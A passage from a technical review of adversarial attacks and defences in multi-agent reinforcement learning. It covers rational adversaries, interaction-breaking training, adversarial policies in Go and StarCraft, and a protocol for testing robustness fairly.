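Adversarial training in a cooperative game can also prevent the adversary's partner from learning. Suppose the hunting game has a third option, scaring the prey away, which gives both predators −1 whatever the other does. An adversary that wants to minimize its partner's reward will always scare the prey away. The partner then gets −1 from every action, so it can't learn which actions are better. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls the adversary's behavior self-sabotage, because it goes against the adversary's own interest in the underlying game.

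Their remedy is to allow the adversary only rational policies, meaning those that would be the best reply to at least one policy its partner might follow. If $O_i$ is agent i's adversarial objective and BR stands for best responses, the agent solves

$$\max_{\pi_i}\; O_i(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_i \in \text{BR}(\pi_{-i}') \;\text{ for some } \pi_{-i}'$$

In the hunting game, this constraint rules out scaring the prey, which is never a best reply, but permits guarding, which is the best reply to a partner that guards. The adversary will therefore guard, and its partner can learn something useful from that. In a zero-sum game, the constraint changes nothing because hurting the opponent is already rational.

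This condition would be hard to check directly, so Rational Policy Gradient enforces it through training. The adversary learns only to maximize its own reward, not to do harm, while playing with a partner called a manipulator. The manipulator chooses its behaviour so that the habits the adversary learns from it will later clash with the victim's. To do this, it takes gradients through the adversary's next learning steps, much as ERNIE's leader-follower training anticipates the attack's response. The method discards the manipulators after training.

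Lauffer and colleagues use the cooking game Overcooked to show how misleading sabotage can be. An existing method, adversarial diversity, aims to find different strategies by training agents to do well with their own kind and badly with other kinds. In a small kitchen, its agents scored 240 with their own kind and 1.25 with other kinds. They recognized unfamiliar partners and stood in front of the plates, but had found no new strategy. Agents trained with CoMeDi, a method meant to prevent this, scored 220 and 2. With the rationality constraint, agents scored 240 in both cases, so this kitchen apparently has no incompatible ways of cooking well.

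The same researchers attacked agents in a game where two players collect coloured coins and earn reward for choosing the same colour. An ordinary attacker minimizes the victim's reward. One rational attacker also minimizes it, but under the constraint. Another searches for partners that cause regret, meaning that a different agent would do well with them but the victim does not.

| How the victim trained | Reward in training | Ordinary attack | Rational attack | Rational attack on regret |
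|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rational adversarial training | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Rational training on regret | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The ordinary attack gives every victim a score of 0, so it cannot distinguish robust agents from fragile ones. The attack on regret can distinguish them, and it reduced the self-play agent's score to 0.16 by finding a partner that another agent could have worked with. The agent given rational training on regret lost only 0.05 of nominal performance and held up well against both rational attacks, though it had trained against this kind of adversary.

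These agents are prepared for unfamiliar partners with sensible habits, but not for hostile ones. The rationality constraint excludes behavior such as blocking the plates, which a hijacked robot may well do. Whether to impose the constraint depends on which kind of partner an engineer expects. The manipulators also made adversarial diversity about three times slower, and the gradients are noisy enough to require large batches. There is no proof that training reaches a truly rational policy, and most of the experiments had only two players.

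### Training on broken cooperation

The adversary that Lee and colleagues use to break up teamwork, described earlier, relies on mutual information. Their method, Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning, measures how much the actions of one group of agents, $G_2$, influence the other group, $G_1$:

$$I(o'_{G_1}, a_{G_1};\, a_{G_2} \mid \tau) = I(o'_{G_1};\, a_{G_2} \mid a_{G_1}, \tau) + I(a_{G_1};\, a_{G_2} \mid \tau)$$

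Here τ is the history and o′ is the next observation. The first term on the right measures how much one group can observe of the other's actions, and the second measures how closely the two groups coordinate. Hiding parts of the observations reduces the first term, and replacing actions reduces the second. MIR3 uses mutual information to restrain the defenders, whereas this method uses it to guide the attack.

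Lee and colleagues score each part of an observation once for each pair of agents, then add up the relevant scores whenever the groups change, because testing every choice of what to hide for every division of the team would take far too long. The smaller group has at most half the agents, and the maximum probability of replacing actions rises by 10% whenever the team wins at least 80% of its battles.

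The comparison includes two defences called ROMANCE and WALL. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposed WALL, which trains teams against an adversary that attacks one agent and then others, such as those whose behaviour changes most in response. All the defences used QMIX. The table gives the percentage of battles won with eight marines on each side, averaged over five seeds.

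| Training method | No attack | ROMANCE's attackers | Wolfpack attack | Interaction-breaking attack | One teammate disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no defence | 92.8 | 70.8 | 14.6 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| ERNIE | 96.9 | 83.4 | 26.7 | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| ROMANCE | 98.1 | 90.0 | 33.3 | 11.0 | 18.8 |
| WALL | 96.5 | 93.7 | 85.5 | 13.5 | 25.4 |
| Interaction-breaking | 99.3 | 97.6 | 79.0 | 88.4 | 87.0 |

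ROMANCE's varied attackers prepared its teams for new attackers of the same type, but much less for a coordinated attack or a disabled teammate. WALL did best against the attack it had trained on, and the interaction-breaking teams were far ahead against the one they had trained on. The last column is the fairest test because no method had trained with a disabled teammate. However, Lee and colleagues chose settings such as the maximum group size partly from results with a disabled teammate in this same battle. That choice alone can't explain a lead of more than 60 percentage points.

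Interaction-breaking teams did best in all six battles with one unit disabled. In a battle with ten mixed units on each side, they won 92.7% of the time with one unit disabled and 58.1% with two, compared with 77.1% and 27.1% for WALL. With one of three marines disabled, they won only 25.0% of the time, though no other method exceeded 3.1%. Recordings suggest that when a marine in a larger team stopped moving, the team coped by pulling weakened marines back, keeping a healthier one in front, and concentrating fire on a single enemy.

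The defence also worked with MAPPO as the base algorithm. In the eight-marine battle, it raised the win rate under the interaction-breaking attack from 4.7% to 95.0% and left performance without an attack almost unchanged. With QMIX, the defence increased training time by an average of 18% across four battles, while ROMANCE and WALL roughly doubled it.

Preparing for partial failure therefore need not reduce nominal performance or require much computation, at least in StarCraft. It is unclear whether MIR3 or interaction-breaking training protects a team better. Each beat ERNIE in its own experiments, but Lee and colleagues tested neither MIR3 nor M3DDPG.

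## Do the gains survive stronger attacks and other kinds of perturbation?

WALL and interaction-breaking training each did best against the attack it had trained on. Researchers have seen the same pattern in robot contests, Go and StarCraft, where a defended agent withstands the attack it was designed to resist but then loses to a newly trained attacker.

### Why a defence can look better than it is

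The test attack often resembles the training attack. RMAAC's test adversaries, for example, came from its own training. Such a test shows that the agents learned to handle the attacks they trained against, but it provides little evidence about how they would perform against other attackers.

The attacker may also have learned too little. If one training run finds a team's weakness with probability 0.4, a tester who trains a single attacker misses the weakness 60% of the time. Training five attackers and keeping the most damaging one reduces that to 8%.

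Gradient-based attacks can fail even when a small change to an observation would do great harm. Suppose a robot reads its distance o from a wall and sets its speed to 10(o − 1), clipped to between −1 and 1. At a distance of 1.2 the speed is 1, and a slightly different reading leaves it at 1, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. But a reading of 0.9 would send the robot backwards at full speed. An attacker that tries ten errors drawn uniformly from between −0.3 and 0.3 has an 84% chance of finding one that reverses the robot.

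Finally, researchers may have tuned their own method but left the baseline at its default settings. The gain they credit to the defence could then come from the tuning.

### Opponents that win by behaving oddly

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked the simulated wrestlers and other robots from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. The victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps against past versions of their opponents, which should have made them robust to a range of play. The attackers trained for 20 million steps against frozen victims, and could observe the victims' actions but not their networks.

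Gleave and colleagues studied a game in which a runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while an attacker trained to play as the blocker won 86%. The attacker never stood up, and its contorted positions on the ground made the runner stumble. When the blocker's position was hidden from the runner, the runner won 99% of its games against the attacker but did worse against ordinary blockers. The attacker therefore won by affecting what the runner observed rather than by physically blocking it. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of the time.

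The runner's observations were accurate throughout, so a changed opponent can cause the same kind of failure as false observations. Training that defends only against small shifts in familiar actions may never expose the agent to such an opponent.

Results also varied between victims that differed only in their random seed. Against three such wrestlers, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One wrestler fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best ordinary opponents did. A test of one trained agent per method could easily have used the strongest or the weakest of the three.

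Further training against the attacker protected the runner from it. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, they found a new attacker that beat the retrained runner, this time by tripping it.

Go has a longer record of attack and defence. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest public Go program, although human amateurs could beat the adversary. The adversary got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured the ring. In response, KataGo's developer added such positions to its training.

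Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The new KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But the adversary then trained further against the new version, using 8% of the computation spent on the defence, and won 92% of games with a slight variation of its old strategy. Tseng and colleagues then alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program beat nearly all the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the program's training computation won 81% of games against it. That adversary won less often when the program had more time to search for moves.

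Three of the intermediate programs had seemed hard to beat, but the last adversary in the series beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. They consider Go a favourable case for defenders because it is zero-sum and the attacker has few legal moves. Most games with several agents and partly shared interests lack these advantages.

### One misled unit in a StarCraft team

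Cooperative teams proved fragile too. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) attacked a team of five StarCraft units trained with QMIX. They trained a policy to find the actions by which one unit would hurt its team most, then altered that unit's observations so that it chose those actions. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%, and its average reward from 20 to 9.4.

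The same experiments show how much a weak attack can overstate a team's robustness. The team still won 28.7% of its battles when the attack took a single gradient step on the unit's observations, but only 3.4% when the unit was made to act at random.

The random baseline also makes the fall to 0% less surprising. With five units on each side, losing one unit's help almost decides the battle, which is why teams in the MIR3 experiments had extra units. The false observations were also far from the true ones. The changes totaled 8.3 on average across 96 values that each range from −1 to 1, about as much as moving four values from one end of their range to the other.

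*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of attack on the same teams. The table gives the percentage of battles won.

| Battle | Method | No attack | False observations | One trained traitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five mixed units | QMIX | 96.9 | 9.4 | 0 |
| | MAPPO | 100 | 65.6 | 0 |
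| Eleven marines | QMIX | 100 | 0 | 6.3 |
| | MAPPO | 100 | 31.3 | 0 |

MAPPO looked much more robust than QMIX to false observations, but it had no advantage against a traitor. Each figure comes from only 32 battles, so 6.3% means two wins. The false observations were generated with a single gradient step, the attack that had proved weak in the 2020 experiments. A stronger search might have lowered MAPPO's 65.6% considerably. In a third test, Guo, Chen and colleagues reversed the sign of the largest 10% of rewards during training. No team trained this way won a battle, and many units had learned to run away from the enemy.

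More recent attacks need less information. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made agents perceive their surroundings inconsistently, so they could no longer work together. The attack worked in 22 environments without access to the agents' networks. Training against attackers does not necessarily stop such attacks. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) targeted one agent at a time in teams trained with ROMANCE, the defence that evolves a varied population of attackers, and still lowered their performance.

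### A joint attack on M3DDPG and two observation defences

The 2025 attack in *SAJA* combines false observations with altered actions. Guo, Liu and Zhou tested it in predator-prey on teams of three predators. At every time step, the attack changes each component of the chosen predators' observations by up to 0.02, and then each component of their actions by up to 0.05. Both changes come from 20 gradient steps meant to lower the critic's estimate and move the actions away from what the predators would normally do.

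The tests compared MADDPG, M3DDPG and MADDPG teams with two defences against false observations, ATLA and PAAD. ATLA trains a team against a learned attacker. PAAD uses an attacker that first picks a harmful action and then looks for an observation that would make an agent take it. The table gives average team rewards.

| Training | No attack | One predator attacked | Two attacked | All three attacked | Loss with all three |
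|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 134.59 | 131.04 | 128.50 | 127.26 | 5.4% |
| M3DDPG | 136.30 | 131.06 | 127.76 | 127.37 | 6.6% |
| PAAD | 140.36 | 134.73 | 130.64 | 130.69 | 6.9% |
| ATLA | 122.34 | 116.15 | 116.60 | 113.83 | 7.0% |

Undefended MADDPG was the most robust by percentage of reward lost, but PAAD had the most reward left. When all three predators were attacked, the four methods ranked in the same order as they did without an attack, so the differences in their attacked scores may mostly reflect how well each team hunts. The PAAD and ATLA teams also trained for twice as many steps as the others.

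Guo, Liu and Zhou conclude that existing defences do not stop the joint attack and may even make a team more vulnerable to it. The first conclusion fits the table, since no defence reduced the percentage lost. The second needs stronger evidence, because M3DDPG lost 8.9 points and MADDPG lost 7.3, a difference of 1.6 with an uncertainty of about 2.8. That uncertainty includes only variation between episodes. Variation between training runs would add to it, but the five evaluation runs per setting appear to have used only one trained team per method.

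The M3DDPG teams were trained with the modified version described earlier. Its single shared critic appears to take only the predators' actions, in which case the imagined adversaries were teammates and never the prey. Its shifts, 0.001 times the raw gradient, may also have been tiny. To match the attack's limit of 0.05 on an action component, that component's gradient would have to be 50. If gradients were much smaller, the shifts barely affected training, and we would expect scores close to MADDPG's. This version therefore gave no clear protection at this setting, but the experiment doesn't show whether the 2019 algorithm would do better with a larger shift.

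Guo, Liu and Zhou also deliberately avoided more destructive attacks, since these might have done so much damage that a joint attack could add nothing. The damage depended heavily on how the attack weighted its aims. Attacking two predators reduced the M3DDPG team's reward by 1.8% when the attack relied almost entirely on the critic, and by 6.3% with the default mixture of aims.

The results also show signs of misleading gradients. When the attack changed only observations, the M3DDPG team earned a reward of 136.52 after 20 gradient steps, slightly more than it earned undisturbed. Random changes of the same size lowered its reward to 132.10. Random changes also did more damage than gradient steps to undefended MADDPG and, most clearly, to FACMAC (180.58 after random changes, 189.20 after gradient steps). A search for harmful observations should do at least as much damage as random errors,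 so the observation attack alone was a poor measure of these teams' worst case.

Guo, Liu and Zhou's theoretical analysis leaves this doubt in place. It bounds the gap between their attack, which considers one time step at a time, and the best possible attack by $2\epsilon_Q/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon_Q$ is the critic's largest error. With their discount factor of 0.85, a critic error of 5 would allow a gap of 67, about half of the team's reward. The proof also omits a term that grows with the damage the attack does.

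### Does robustness carry over to other disturbances?

The October 2025 study by Li, Mao and colleagues is better suited to this question because it exposed the same trained teams to many disturbances. Its 82,620 experiments combine 18 tasks, 34 versions of the training settings, 5 random seeds and 27 tests. One test had no disturbance. Thirteen measured performance during a disturbance, six with false observations, six with altered actions and one with changed dynamics. The other 13 measured resilience, meaning how well a team recovers after the disturbance ends.

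Robustness also carried over poorly between disturbances that affected every agent and disturbances that affected only one. Li, Mao and colleagues use this to explain why M3DDPG agents, which train against small shifts in everyone's actions, can fail when one agent's behavior changes a lot. That agrees with the hunting game, in which a predator trained against small shifts never learns to guard. But the study did not include M3DDPG. When only one agent was disturbed, the disturbance was also usually twice as large as the one each agent received when all were affected, so the poor carry-over could be partly due to the size of the disturbance rather than the number of agents.

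Resilience, the ability to recover from a disturbed state, is a separate skill from performing well during a disturbance. In one drone task, two drones reached their goals from a disturbed starting position but drifted off target while their observations were false. In another, drones coped with extra obstacles but overshot the goal when they started close to it, apparently because they had rarely been in that situation during training.

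A team's performance without disturbance predicted its performance well under mild disturbances, but less well under severe ones. Tests with small perturbations therefore mostly measure ordinary skill, which may be why the joint attack did not change the ranking of the four predator teams.

### How much do ordinary settings matter?

Li, Mao and colleagues also varied 15 ordinary training settings, such as learning rates, network size and exploration noise. In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing one setting had a larger effect than switching between MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO. Using a higher learning rate for the critic than for the actor usually improved all three measures, as did using Leaky ReLU, an activation function that passes on a small signal where an ordinary ReLU outputs zero. Several standard practices, including giving all agents the same network, often made results worse.

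The table shows the average improvement from using the best settings for each task. The second row compares ERNIE, the smoothness penalty, using settings chosen for undefended teams with ERNIE at its default settings.

| Training | No disturbance | During disturbance | Recovery afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a defence | +52.6% | +34.8% | +60.3% |
| ERNIE | +89.4% | +65.8% | +83.0% |

Improvements this large could easily hide the effect of a defence or be mistaken for it. This makes it hard to interpret comparisons between a tuned new method and an untuned baseline, including when the baseline is M3DDPG.

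The figures do not show that tuning can replace a defence. The middle column measures reward during a disturbance, so it rises whenever a team gets better at its task, even if the disturbance lowers its reward by as much as before. The study also does not compare tuned ERNIE with tuned undefended teams, which would show what the penalty adds.

The reported improvements are probably somewhat too high as well, because Li, Mao and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best combined score on the same three measures they report. One of their recommendations, early stopping, saves whichever version of a team had the highest combined score during training, so it is almost certain to help. It raised reward during disturbances by an average of 13.6%. A fair estimate would require choosing the settings with one set of disturbances and testing them with another.

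### A test protocol

A comparison of M3DDPG with MADDPG that avoids these problems could run as follows.

1. **Train fairly.** Train at least five teams per method from different random seeds, and let each method try the same number of settings. Include a version of M3DDPG that shifts actions in random directions. Keep the attacks used for tuning out of the final test.
2. **Measure nominal performance.** Freeze each team and record its return with its usual partners and opponents.
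3. **Train new attackers against every frozen team.** Use at least five starting points and two learning algorithms, one of which does not use the team's gradients. Continue until the damage levels off. Also try the attackers trained against the other teams.
4. **Vary the perturbation size.** Start at zero and increase it until every team fails. Add random disturbances of each size.
5. **Test each kind of disturbance separately.** Change the opponents, a teammate's actions, the observations and the dynamics in turn. Disturb one agent and then all of them, using the same size for both.
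6. **Report every score.** For each size, give the return under the most damaging attacker next to the nominal return, with the variation between training seeds.

The most important step in testing a defence is retraining the attackers, as M3DDPG's original attack test and the MIR3 comparison did. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a defence called PATROL stopped working once the attackers were retrained under changed conditions.

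For attacks on actions, the perturbation size can be the probability that the attacker replaces an agent's action at each step. At 0, the opponent or teammate acts as usual, and at 1, the attacker has full control. An attacker with more control can always imitate a weaker one, so the worst-case return cannot rise as the size increases. If the measured return rises by more than chance would explain, or if random disturbances do more harm than the attacker, the attacker has not learned well enough.

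The most damaging of several attackers will look slightly stronger than it is, because luck partly determines which one does the most damage. Testers can avoid this by choosing the attacker on one set of episodes and scoring it on another. Each team must also face the same number of attackers, since a team's lowest score tends to drop as more attackers are tried.

Nominal scores are necessary because a defence can reduce performance more than the attack it is meant to stop. Several defences did so in the single-agent tests of *RoAd-RL* (2026). One agent in a simulated highway task was largely robust until the researchers added defences that distorted its observations.

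The size of the gain also depends on how the scores are summarized. In Ahmed's path-finding experiments, the second defence improved on the first by 18.3 percentage points under the worst of 21 disturbances, but by only 2.4 points on average. An engineer can use the average to estimate performance under mixed faults, but the worst score is more relevant to a deliberate attack.

Testing one kind of disturbance requires 300 attackers, because each of the three methods has five teams and each team faces five attackers at each of four perturbation sizes. Each attacker is a single-agent training run, so the amount of computation is manageable in the particle world. For slower simulators, it would be better to test fewer sizes than to train fewer attackers per size, because a poorly trained attacker makes every score unreliable.
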